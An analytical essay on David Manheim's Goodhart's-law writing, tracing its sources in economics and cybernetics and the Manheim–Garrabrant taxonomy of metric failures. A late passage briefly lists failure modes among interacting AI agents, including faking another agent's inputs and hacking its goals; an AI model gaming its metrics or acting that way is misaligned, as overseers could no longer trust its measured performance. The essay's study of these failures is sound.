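# "Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals": David Manheim's essay on Goodhart's law

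## The essay and the ideas it builds on

*Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* is an essay about how organizations drift from their goals when they manage by metrics. David Manheim, a policy researcher with a background in finance, published it on 29 September 2016 on Ribbonfarm, a blog of long essays on organizations, technology and culture that Venkatesh Rao founded in 2007. The essay starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Manheim claims that most organizations, and most people, have only a rough idea of what they want, so they end up pursuing whatever is easy to measure.

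The argument depends on distinguishing measures, metrics and goals. A measure is any number that describes the state of a system. A metric is a measure that somebody uses to make decisions or hand out rewards. A goal is what the person or organization wants, whether or not anyone has stated it. The reading on a bathroom scale is a measure. It becomes a metric when an employer's wellness scheme pays staff for every kilogram they lose. The goal is presumably better health, but losing a kilogram of water earns the same payment as losing a kilogram of fat, so an employee can drink nothing the evening before the weigh-in and collect the money without getting any healthier.

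### The June essay

The September essay is a sequel to *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, which Manheim published on the same blog in June 2016. In most of the sequel, he takes the earlier essay's conclusions for granted.

The June essay begins with the reasons for measuring anything. People use metrics in place of intuition, which is often wrong, trust, which is often misplaced, and an understanding of complex systems, which may be beyond anyone. Manheim thinks this has mostly helped, and writes that the world seems to have improved wherever metrics spread, though he offers no data for it. He also thinks each substitution has a drawback. The firefighters whom the psychologist Gary Klein studied made excellent decisions without measuring anything, so a metric can be worse than the experienced judgment it replaces. A manager can rely on a number instead of trusting an employee only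 if the manager trusts whoever collected the data. Testing companies address this by having some people watch for cheating, others grade anonymous papers, and others with no stake in the scores write the questions. That works, but it costs money and makes the system more complex.

Manheim thinks the real problem is complexity. A metric reduces many dimensions to one. In his example from economics, describing how *g* kinds of goods are distributed among *n* people requires (*n* − 1) × *g* numbers, since the last person gets the remainder. For a thousand people and fifty goods, that is 49,950 numbers. Economists compress these into a single figure for social utility, so very different distributions can have the same score.

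The compressed number also carries no information about causes. Manheim illustrates this with a diagram from Cosma Shalizi's course notes at Carnegie Mellon University, where statistics majors take course 401 and then 402. Grades in the two courses are correlated only because both depend on what the student learns in 401, which 402 builds on. The 401 grade itself has no effect on the 402 grade.

Anyone who only wants to predict 402 grades can ignore all this and use the 401 grade plus a survey of how much each student likes statistics. A department that wants to raise 402 grades, however, could cut students' workload or improve the teaching in 401, and both should help. It could also give better grades in 401, which is easier but wouldn't raise 402 grades. In the notation of causal inference, the expected 402 grade given that a student earned an A in 401 is high, but the expected 402 grade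 given *do*(401 grade = A), where the department assigns the A regardless of the student's work, is the class average.

People might avoid this mistake if they kept in mind the difference between a metric and what it measures, but Manheim argues that they reify the metric, coming to treat the number as the thing it stands for. For example, schools tell teachers to improve learning, which test scores measure, so teachers try to raise test scores. One way is to teach pupils to plug each multiple-choice answer into the equation until one fits, instead of solving it.

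The June essay then concludes that because nobody can get a metric exactly right, the pressure in the system will always drive the metric and the goal apart. Manheim's examples support a narrower claim, since they only show how a metric can fail. The statistics courses even suggest a repair, because a department that knows the diagram can aim at learning instead of grades.

### Three versions of the law

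In June, Manheim quoted Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a metric, it ceases to be a good measure." In September, he admitted that he "cheated" with this paraphrase and went back to the original.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, coined the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. His paper there, reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*, dealt with Britain's troubled experience with a new system of monetary control after 1971. In a short account titled *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that central banks wanted to control inflation, and that each chose as an intermediate target whichever measure of the money supply had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash could explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the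 breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. He told the conference that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and was surprised when people took it seriously.

Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programs, had reached a similar conclusion slightly earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. He wrote that the more heavily officials rely on a quantitative indicator in making social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it should monitor. Campbell counted these as two laws, and one of his examples illustrates both.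 When officials judge police departments by the share of crimes they solve, officers can record complaints only after solving them, which corrupts the number. Prosecutors can also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to old burglaries, some of which he may not have committed, and this corrupts the justice system itself.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim's June wording replaces "target" with "metric".

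Goodhart says that a relationship between two quantities breaks down, such as the one between the money supply and national income. Strathern says that the measure itself fails. Campbell adds that the activity being measured is also damaged, and he treats both effects as matters of degree. Goodhart's account also allows for misconduct by the authorities, who have their own reasons to show that they met a target they set.

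Dan Davies, who writes about management and economics, argues in *goodhart's law, slight return* that the popular version of the law cannot be right. Aiming a vaccination program at reducing smallpox cases does not make the number of cases a bad measure of smallpox. Davies adds that Goodhart advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets as such. On this view, Goodhart's law applies to proxies, and a number that directly records the desired result is exempt. A reader commented that only detected or reported cases are counted, and that a health service could lower that number by testing less. The comment seems right, and would leave far fewer measures exempt, though an honest count of cases is still much harder to game than, say, the number of leaflets handed out.

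Manheim credits Campbell more than Goodhart for the law as people now cite it. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), he writes that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently. He also calls Goodhart's original statement "false, at least sometimes", arguing that regularities collapse for identifiable reasons and should survive where those reasons are absent. His criticism applies to the word "any" in Goodhart's statement, though Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend" to collapse. Manheim is also retreating from his position in June, that metric and goal were bound to diverge. The September essay therefore needs to explain when they diverge, and Manheim draws on economics and cybernetics to do so.

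### Principals and agents

The essay's economics comes from the principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee, who has their own aims and whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. A fixed salary gives the agent no financial reason to work hard. Manheim credits the economist Stephen Ross with first formalizing the standard solution, which is to pay a base amount *a* plus a bonus *b* × *m*, where *m* is some measure of success. The agent now gains from raising *m*, and the principal gains too if *m* tracks what the principal wants. But because the bonus depends on a measure, the solution has every weakness of measures that the June essay described. Drug companies look for the cheapest way to meet the regulator's approval requirements, and employees who understand the pay formula work toward the bonus, without any of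 them opposing the larger purpose. Manheim concludes that Goodhart's law is "just principal-agent conflicts in regulatory, as opposed to contractual, domains".

### The Good Regulator theorem

To explain when control can succeed, Manheim uses a theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. On his reading, regulating a system optimally requires predicting perfectly what will happen in every state. Engineers can do this for simple machines, but nobody can do it for a company or an economy. Every model of such a system leaves something out, which the agents inside the system will find and exploit.

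The paper proves much less than this. In its setup, a system can be in various states *S*, a regulator responds with actions *R*, and the state and action together determine an outcome *Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*). The states occur with fixed probabilities *p*(*S*). A regulator is described by *p*(*R*|*S*), the probability of each action in each state. An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which measures how scattered they are and is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

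Suppose that in the same state, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome *z*₂. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes *z*₁ and *z*₂ more unequal in frequency, would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one action per state and discard the others without changing the outcomes. This gives a function *h* from states to actions. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator has this form, and "model" in the theorem means only this function.

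This is a very undemanding sense of "model". A function may give the same output for many states, or even for all of them. If a building is so well insulated that one heating setting gives the same indoor temperature all year, a controller that never changes the setting is an optimal regulator and counts as a "model" of the weather, though it contains no information about the weather. Manheim's stronger reading has a basis in the paper's abstract, and he quotes Conant and Ashby's statement there that the regulator must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated". They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they say that other regulators can be equally successful without being models, and are merely more complicated than they need to be.

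Later readers have criticized the good regulator theorem. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), notes that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that just copied its input to its output would count as a model. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* describes the main result as correct but trivial. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader objected that a low-entropy outcome can be bad, since a regulator that does nothing predictably leaves the streets full of garbage. Wentworth replied that the outcome variable can be chosen so that minimizing its entropy amounts to maximizing whatever you value, but he conceded that the original proof does not cover that construction.

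Stronger results exist that do not require perfect prediction. In Wentworth's version, the regulator receives some information early, has to store it in limited memory, and only later learns which of many possible tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the best regulator with the smallest memory has to store everything the early information implies about the system. What it stores is a model in the ordinary sense, though only as certain as the early information. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start from artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as holding beliefs about its environment, so the model depends partly on the observer's interpretation.

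Without the strong reading, Manheim has no proof that an imperfect model rules out good control. He calls it a rule that nobody can control a system without a model faithful enough to predict it. That may be a sensible rule of thumb, but Conant and Ashby's theorem does not establish it. Manheim also reverses the theorem when he says that a metric that represented everything correctly would work, and that this is "exactly" what Conant and Ashby proved. They proved that successful regulation implies the existence of a mapping, but did not prove that a regulator equipped with a model will succeed.

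The fixed *p*(*S*) is the most awkward assumption for an essay about Goodhart's law. Conant and Ashby allow the probabilities to drift slowly, but their proof doesn't cover changes caused by the regulator's actions. Such a change occurs when employees learn the bonus formula and rearrange their work around it.

The incentive argument still holds because it doesn't depend on the theorem. A bonus rewards whatever raises the measure, and agents who know the formula will find the gaps between it and the goal. The damage depends on how large those gaps are and how hard the agents exploit them. Where both are small, a rough metric may work well enough for years. Manheim partly concedes this when he says that perfect models don't exist and that managers have to cope without them.

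## How a strong metric displaces a vague goal

If every metric has gaps, an organization needs some way to notice when people exploit them, and a clear goal would provide one. Manheim scatters his account of what happens without one among remarks on novels, chess and startups, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Most people and organizations have underspecified goals, rough ideas that many different outcomes would fit.
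2. Without a clear goal, people turn to whatever is easy to measure, both to decide what to do and to justify what they did.
3. The people inside a system exploit the gaps that any simplified metric leaves.
4. A metric pushes everyone in one definite direction, and a rough idea does not. The metric therefore decides where the organization goes, unless something equally strong opposes it.

A metric is "overpowered" relative to how clearly its goal is defined. Manheim borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule for fiction that an author who turns Frodo into a Jedi has to give Sauron the Death Star. Measuring calls handled per hour may do no harm in a call center whose manager listens to calls and can tell whether the problem was solved, but the same metric is overpowered in a call center where nobody has decided what the calls are for.

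Manheim thinks the imbalance gets worse as a company grows. A few founders who share an idea can manage without metrics, but once they start to delegate, they need numbers in place of trust. Their new employees mostly want a big payout or a stable job, and their investors want returns, so the founders' rough idea competes with several definite ones. Employees of a "lost" organization also need to justify themselves, most easily with a good number. Manheim thinks this draws in even people who would gladly have served the company's purpose.

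### The screenshots

Manheim's most detailed evidence is his own use of Twitter. In the Ribbonfarm essay, he describes using it heavily without any particular purpose and being drawn toward followers, retweets and "engagements". When he posted links to his work, he got much more engagement if he included a screenshot of an interesting passage. When he looked more closely at the analytics, he found that people were clicking on the image to read it and not opening the link, so the screenshot raised engagement while fewer people read the work itself. Snarky comments similarly got retweets and likes but led to few exchanges with the people he wanted to talk to.

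Nobody was paying Manheim for engagement, so a metric can evidently influence a person's behavior even without a conflict between employer and employee. But when he saw the analytics, he immediately knew that he cared about readers, a goal he'd had all along without stating it. The argument depends on such goals, because a metric can only lead people astray if they want something, even vaguely. The essay opens with Alice telling the Cheshire Cat that she doesn't much care where she goes. If that were strictly true, no road could be the wrong one for her.

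Manheim also makes a statistical claim. A metric may be an unbiased estimator of the goal over all the available options, meaning that its errors average out to zero, and still be biased over the options that people choose when they try to maximize it. The following numbers are an invented illustration, not Manheim's. Suppose there are nine kinds of post, and each gains some readers and earns an engagement score:

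| Kind of post | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

Readers gained per post and scores both average 4.2, because the score is one too low for eight kinds of post and eight too high for the screenshot. The two rows have a correlation of about 0.45, which most offices would consider respectable. Using the score a little helps, since somebody who sticks to the five top-scoring kinds gains 5.6 readers per post on average, more than somebody who posts at random. Using it as hard as possible does harm, since somebody who posts only the top scorer, the screenshot, gains 2 readers per post, less than half the average.

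Anyone who can see the row of readers will drop the screenshot, and the score then ranks the other eight kinds perfectly. A person who hasn't settled on readers as the goal sees only the scores, so the screenshot looks like their best work.

Manheim argues that repairing a metric against one group of people trying to maximize it may not protect it from others. An employee who wants this year's bonus and one who wants a promotion will look for different loopholes, so closing the first employee's may leave the second's open. He claims only that an unbiased metric isn't guaranteed to stay unbiased when people search for loopholes in this way.

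### How inevitable is it?

Elsewhere in the essay, Manheim goes further and calls distortion "inevitable". This is hard to reconcile with much of what he says around it, at least if he means distortion large enough to matter. He grants that a lack of goals is rarely even a noticeable handicap for an organization that doesn't mind wandering. He also points out that markets and ecosystems can produce order although nobody sets a goal for the whole. Even his Twitter numbers mostly matched what he wanted.

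Manheim also thinks sales departments use metrics very well. Sales are easy to count, a small adjustment turns the count into a measure of profitability, and commissions reward salespeople for it. He sees trouble in the rest of the company, when salespeople promise features at low prices and the engineers have to build an inferior product. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, he is more careful and calls the problem unavoidable "in some forms", which fits his examples better.

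Sales metrics can also go wrong even when sales are the goal. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far from the target near the end of the month, or has already passed it, she gains by delaying sales until the next month. A flat commission on every sale removes that incentive.

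Holmström's larger example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which pushed its branch managers to sell existing customers more products and measured their performance daily. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million. It paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström thinks the damage to its reputation cost far more. It is hard to blame this on a vague goal, because a bank wants profitable customers and everyone there would have known that opening an empty account didn't produce one.

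### When the goal is clear

Economists had a model of this kind of failure 25 years before Manheim's essay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) extended the principal–agent problem to jobs with several tasks, where pay affects how people divide their effort as well as how hard they work. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

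One of the paper's results concerns a contractor who renovates a house. The contractor puts effort *t*₁ into things nobody can measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail, and effort *t*₂ into finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure. The cost of effort is *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), so an hour on either task is equally tiring. The contractor doesn't mind working up to some total, even without a bonus. The homeowner's benefit is *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), with *B*(0, *t*₂) = 0, so a punctual job done without care is worthless. The homeowner pays the contractor α*x* + β, where *x* is the measure of punctuality, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed fee.

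If α is positive, only effort spent on punctuality earns money, so the contractor puts everything into punctuality and the homeowner gets a worthless job. If α is negative, the contractor neglects punctuality and does less work overall. If α is zero, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, no matter how accurately the homeowner can measure punctuality. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that this is why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time. Commercial construction contracts often do, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

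This result is extreme because the two tasks compete for exactly the same effort and one of them is indispensable. The teaching example allows for milder cases. Let *B*₁ be the value of a little more effort on tested skills and *B*₂ the value of a little more on untested ones. The best bonus rate for test scores is then

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂),

divided by a term that grows with the noise in the test and the teacher's dislike of risk. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ comes from the teacher's cost of effort, and measures how much untested teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of tested teaching. Suppose the teacher gives up half a unit, and untested teaching is worth twice as much. The two terms cancel, and the school should pay no bonus at all. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the ratio is negative and the best bonus is larger.

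The employer in this model knows *B* exactly, so a metric can displace even a perfectly clear goal if it misses something valuable that competes for the same effort. This weakens Manheim's diagnosis, but the formula also suggests that vagueness makes the gap between the metric and the goal much harder to correct. To set the right bonus, a school board has to know *B*₂. A board that has never decided what curiosity is worth can't do the subtraction, and if it leaves the second term out, it will pay too much for test scores.

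The two accounts also lead to different advice. Manheim looks for a force strong enough to oppose the metric, while Holmström and Milgrom would often weaken the metric. Economists call pay that rises steeply with measured performance "high-powered", and Holmström argues that companies are usually right to avoid it. Paying less for quantity is one way to get more quality, because employees then lose less pay by taking care.

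Another option is to split the job. In the 1991 model, the employer does best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak ones. Manheim considers similarly dividing whole companies into units with their own goals and metrics. He agrees that this works for manufacturers, distributors and shops, which can deal with each other through contracts. For more entangled work, he draws on the economist Ronald Coase's explanation that companies exist largely because a manager can coordinate people more cheaply than a set of contracts can, so splitting up the work brings those costs back.

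### Mission as a counterweight

Manheim would counter the metric with a mission, a shared sense of purpose. He takes the idea from the political scientist James Q. Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*. Wilson calls the people who do an organization's basic work "operators", and he classifies organizations by whether managers can observe what the operators do and whether they can observe the results.

The answers form a grid with four cells. Where managers can observe both the work and its results, metrics have the best chance of working. Where they see only the work, they can enforce procedures without knowing whether the procedures help. Where they see only the results, they can reward success but may not know what produced it. Where they see neither, there is almost nothing reliable to measure, and Manheim says this is why education was such an easy target in his June essay.

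A mission can work in all four cells. Wilson wrote that operators who share it will act as the head of the organization would have acted in their place, so the manager doesn't have to watch them or count anything. But Wilson also thought vague goals make it hard to give operators "a simple and vivid understanding of what they are supposed to do". An organization that doesn't know what it wants will have trouble writing a mission, too. Manheim partly accepts this, since he says somebody still has to turn the mission into a goal and divide the goal into pieces that individuals can work on. His remedy suits an organization whose purpose is easy to understand and hard to measure, but it offers much less to one whose leaders haven't decided what they want.

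Manheim also cites a theorem about teams. As he describes it, people dividing a fixed total cannot reach an arrangement that is both stable and efficient unless they ignore the budget. He argues that a mission avoids this problem by giving people a way to increase the total.

In Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), a team's output depends on how hard everyone works, and the members' shares must add up to the whole output. Border's lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, give a short proof that runs roughly as follows. Suppose all *n* members work the efficient amount, and then one slacks off slightly, so that output falls by ε. The effort this member saves is also worth about ε, since otherwise the team would gain from more work or less. To deter the slacking, this member's share must therefore fall by about ε. But output alone doesn't reveal who slacked, so every member's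 share must fall by that much, for a total of about *n*ε. The team has only ε less to divide, so with two or more members, the shares can't all fall by enough to deter slacking and still add up to the whole output.

Increasing the total to be shared doesn't help, because the theorem already covers cases where the total can grow. Holmström's own solution is an owner outside the team who doesn't have to pay out everything the team produces. For example, the owner can pay a team bonus only when output reaches a target, and keep the money otherwise.

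A mission could still help by changing what people want, which is a different reason from Manheim's. Two partners who split their income equally each receive 50 cents of every extra dollar either one produces. If each also values the work itself at 50 cents per dollar of output, each has as much reason to work as a sole owner would.

Manheim accepts that a strong enough mission might align people without metrics, but he recommends using both. Metrics keep behavior from drifting, and a mission whose goals workers understand should "assist in moderating the perverse effects of metrics".

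### Mission against pay in Pakistan

In *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (2023), the economist Muhammad Yasir Khan compared the two tools and their combination in a field experiment with 710 community health workers in Haripur, a district in northern Pakistan. Their job would be hard to manage by Wilson's criteria. The workers, all women, were supposed to visit every household in their area each month, about 156 on average, to examine pregnant women and children and give health advice. Their managers monitored neither the visits nor what happened during them. The workers earned a fixed salary, and by local accounts nobody ever lost the job.

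Khan randomly assigned the workers to groups. One group of 267 attended three monthly sessions, where they watched and discussed a video of the district health officer explaining the program's mission, to leave no mother or child without basic health services. Another 89 could earn 25 rupees for each household they visited above their earlier number, up to 500 rupees a month (2.9% of their salary). Another 89 had both the sessions and the bonus, and 89 had neither. The rest attended a placebo training with the same refresher course in basic skills as the mission groups, but no discussion of the mission. Each month, surveyors asked ten random households per worker whether she had visited and what she had done.

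The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with workers who had neither the sessions nor the bonus. The last two columns include only households that a worker visited.

| | Household visited | Antenatal check, if pregnant | Tuberculosis screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 35.3% | 35.9% | 36.0% |
| Mission | +5.7 | +6.0 | +5.0 |
| Bonus | +9.7 | +0.7 (not significant) | 0.0 (not significant) |
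| Both | +7.1 | +5.6 | +4.5 |

The placebo training had no significant effect on visits, so the refresher course and the meetings probably don't explain the result. The bonus, which paid only for visits, raised visits most. Workers with both the mission training and the bonus made fewer visits than those with the bonus alone, and so earned less, but they did more on each visit. Khan concludes that the mission led them to spread their effort over the whole job. This fits Manheim's hope that a mission will moderate a metric. In the *American Economic Review* version, Khan (2025) also attributes better health among local children to the broader improvement from the mission training.

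The comparison changes when it includes the households that nobody visited. In the online appendix to the published article, Khan combines the unpaid tasks into an index and calculates it across all households. The bonus alone raised this index by 0.19 standard deviations, both treatments together by 0.17, and the mission alone by 0.13. Workers with the bonus did no more unpaid work per visit, but they did more in total because they made many more visits. The department's senior managers had expected this. They chose a simple bonus because they thought a worker who reached a home would do the unpaid tasks too. A home visit is a good metric because a worker can't examine a child without making one.

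The mission's effect lasted longer. In the month after the experiment ended, workers who had attended only the mission sessions were still 5.1 points more likely to visit a household. By then, neither the bonus group nor the combined group differed clearly from the comparison group, which counts against Manheim's preference for using both.

Khan's experiment is good evidence that a mission can motivate people who already have secure jobs and fixed pay, but it is a weak test of whether a mission can restrain an overpowered metric. The bonus was small, at most 2.9% of salary, and it rewarded a number close to what the department wanted. The department's purpose was also clear from the start, and its managers had merely neglected to talk about it.

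## From the essay to four kinds of metric failure

The essay groups very different failures under Goodhart's law, including employees who chase a bonus, drug companies that look for the cheapest route to approval, and Manheim's own screenshots. On 30 December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a post on the forum LessWrong that distinguished at least four mechanisms. Manheim replied in the comments that only the adversarial one was something Goodhart might have meant. He linked to his June 2016 essay, where he thought he had shown that the dynamics were more complicated. But he granted that Garrabrant had been "much more concise", and said he should formalize his own ideas too.

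Manheim and Garrabrant published their joint paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, in March 2018. It credits the four categories to Garrabrant's post and adds a formal setting and subcategories. In the first draft of *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim thanks Garrabrant and another researcher, Abram Demski, for first prompting his interest in Goodhart's law.

The paper describes a system by its possible states *s*. The regulator's goal *G*(*s*) and the metric *M*(*s*) each assign a number to every state. Because the regulator can't act on *G* directly, it sets a threshold *c* and allows only the states where *M*(*s*) ≥ *c*, much as a university admits only applicants above a certain test score. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relation between *M* and *G* to collapse.

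### Regressional and extremal failure

In regressional failure, the metric is the goal plus random noise:

*M* = *G* + noise.

Anyone who selects for a high *M* also selects for high noise. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Each contributes half the variance of *M*, so a score of 4 predicts a goal value of only 2. The regulator will be disappointed but should still pick the highest score, because a score of 6 predicts a goal value of 3. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. Garrabrant calls it the most benign of the four kinds and suggests estimating the winner's true value with a second measure whose errors are unrelated to the first's.

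In extremal failure, selecting harder eventually does harm. Garrabrant imagines a proxy and a goal that are correlated and normally distributed, except that only points inside a large circle can exist. Let the correlation be 0.8 and the radius 5 (the numbers are invented). A proxy value of 2 then predicts a goal value of 1.6, and a proxy value of 3 predicts about 2.4. Farther out, the circle increasingly limits the goal value. At a proxy value of 4.5 the goal can't exceed 2.2, at 4.9 it can't reach 1, and at 5 it must be 0. Somebody who takes the best of a hundred points by the proxy will do well, but somebody who searches through enough points will end up at the edge, with a goal value no better than that of a point picked at random. Ordinary data would rarely reveal this, because hardly any points lie near that edge.

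Similarly, tall people tend to be better basketball players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 meters, needed leg braces to walk.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two sources of extremal failure. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the regulator has fitted a simple formula to ordinary cases, such as a straight line to a gentle curve, and the formula gets worse as selection moves away from those cases. The other is a change in regime, where the relation itself differs beyond some point *a*:

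*G* = *M* + *x* if *M* ≤ *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* if *M* > *a*.

A wind gauge has this problem if it reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. An engineer who knows exactly how measured wind relates to damage on ordinary days will still underestimate the damage from a storm.

### Causal failure

In both failures, the regulator only chooses among states that could have occurred anyway. Causal failure occurs when the regulator's action on the system changes how the metric relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where the regulator can act.

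In one case, the metric and the goal share a cause. For example, results on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everybody in test-taking, pupils differ less in that skill, and a result on one test becomes a poorer guide to the other. The pupils may still be better off, but the metric is now less useful for deciding what to do next.

Another is an intermediary, a step on the causal path from the goal to the metric. For example, an infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. A drug that only lowers the temperature will improve the reading without treating the infection.

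The regulator can also set the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. This is the mistake in Manheim's June essay, where a department hands out A's in course 401 to raise grades in course 402.

Garrabrant notes that causal failure disappears if the regulator only selects. For example, a department that recruits students who earned an A in 401 will get good students. The paper adds that causal failure can happen without any misunderstanding. A company may know exactly how wind speed relates to power and still find that a large group of windmills slows the wind.

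### Adversarial failure

In adversarial failure, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse through any of the mechanisms above. The paper splits this category by whether the regulator has given the agent an incentive.

Adversarial misalignment is the paper's term for the case without an incentive. The agent knows which metric the regulator will select on and prepares for it. The regulator's metric is *M*ᴿ = *G*ᴿ + *X*, where *G*ᴿ is the regulator's goal and *X* is everything else that affects the score. The agent pursues *M*ᴬ = *G*ᴬ × *X*, where *G*ᴬ is its own goal. A high *M*ᴬ goes with a high *G*ᴬ when *X* is positive and a low *G*ᴬ when *X* is negative. Over all states these effects cancel out, at least if *X* has a mean of zero, a condition the paper leaves out. But a regulator that selects high scores will keep mostly states with a positive *X*, and in those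 the agent achieves its goal.

Suppose a ministry gives extra money to schools with high test scores, and a publisher sells workbooks that are useful only for drilling. This policy favors schools that drill, which are the publisher's customers. The publisher profits from a flaw in the metric even though it has never dealt with the ministry.

With an incentive, the paper speaks of a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as doubtful, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more of them than before. In the model, the regulator adds its metric to whatever the agent already wanted:

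new goal = old goal + *M*ᴿ.

The agent then looks for a cause of *M*ᴿ that had never varied and that the regulator therefore overlooked. Nobody bred cobras before the reward, so the authorities had no reason to think about breeding. In a non-causal version, the agent changes nothing and only picks favorable cases. A surgeon paid according to survival rates could do this by turning away the sickest patients.

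### Objections to the categories

*Regressional* failure may not belong on the list. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a later forum post, argues that if seven-foot basketball players are better on average than shorter ones, height is an imperfect measure of ability, but a coach who selects on it doesn't make it a worse one. The post suggests using Goodhart's name only for failures beyond the error that comes with any imperfect measure.

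The numbers above mostly support this. With standard normal goal and noise, the best prediction of the goal is half the score, whether the score is 1 or 6, and this holds however strong the selection is. The correlation between score and goal falls from 0.71 among all candidates to about 0.37 among the top 8%, who score above 2. The post mentions this fall but says Garrabrant probably didn't have it in mind. Manheim evidently did, because the 2018 draft of *Building Less Flawed Metrics* opens its list of problems with it. But a lower correlation within a narrower group doesn't make the metric a worse guide to whom to pick. Manheim's first comment to Garrabrant is closer to the objection than to the paper.

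The post also describes "adversarial" as too broad, since it covers nearly everything that can go wrong when one party delegates to another. It suggests dividing the category by what is wrong with the incentive. Sometimes the highest reward goes to the wrong outcome. Sometimes the incentive is wrong only locally, as when a tax takes 10% of incomes up to some limit but 15% of the entire income for anyone above it, so a small raise that crosses the limit leaves people poorer. And sometimes the agent corrupts the information, as when executives inflate reported earnings to collect a bonus.

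Manheim replied that the paper had already described the adversarial category as less clear than the others and in need of more work. He had attempted that work in another paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), which lists five failures among interacting agents: accidentally steering a system, coordinating badly, exploiting a mismatch of goals, faking or filtering another agent's inputs, and taking over another agent's goals or hacking it outright. In his reply, he argued that all five are at root single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. His only response on regressional failure was to recommend further reading.

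### Where the essay's cases fit

Most of the essay's company examples are cobra effects, because the bonus in a standard contract, *b* × *m*, is a term the regulator adds to the agent's own goal. The drug companies are closer to adversarial misalignment, because the regulator doesn't pay them and merely approves the drugs that pass.

"Adversarial" is a strong word for a company's agents, who Manheim writes in the Ribbonfarm essay "aren't necessarily against the larger goal" and merely pursue their own. Since they don't try to make the gap between metric and goal as wide as possible, he expects the correlation to collapse, not reverse. Garrabrant's model assumes more conflict, because the agent and the regulator compete for the same resources and the agent gains when the regulator loses. The joint paper requires only that their goals differ, which fits the essay better. But indifferent agents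 can still cause a reversal. The cobra breeders in the story had nothing against public safety, yet their breeding left more snakes than before.

Manheim's use of Twitter is closest to causal failure. He changed how he posted, and the screenshot raised engagement in a way that didn't depend on anyone reading the work. None of the paper's three interventions fits perfectly. Setting the metric directly comes nearest, but in that model the goal doesn't change, whereas the screenshot lost him readers. The case becomes extremal if we treat his options as a fixed set, like the nine kinds of post in the earlier table. That table follows the change-in-regime formula exactly, with *x* = 1 for scores up to 7 and *y* = −8 above. According to the paper, its categories often occur together, but here the category of a single event depends on how we describe it.

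### Goals that nobody has settled

Every formula in the paper contains *G*. The regulator may be unable to observe *G* or write it down, but it has a value in every state.

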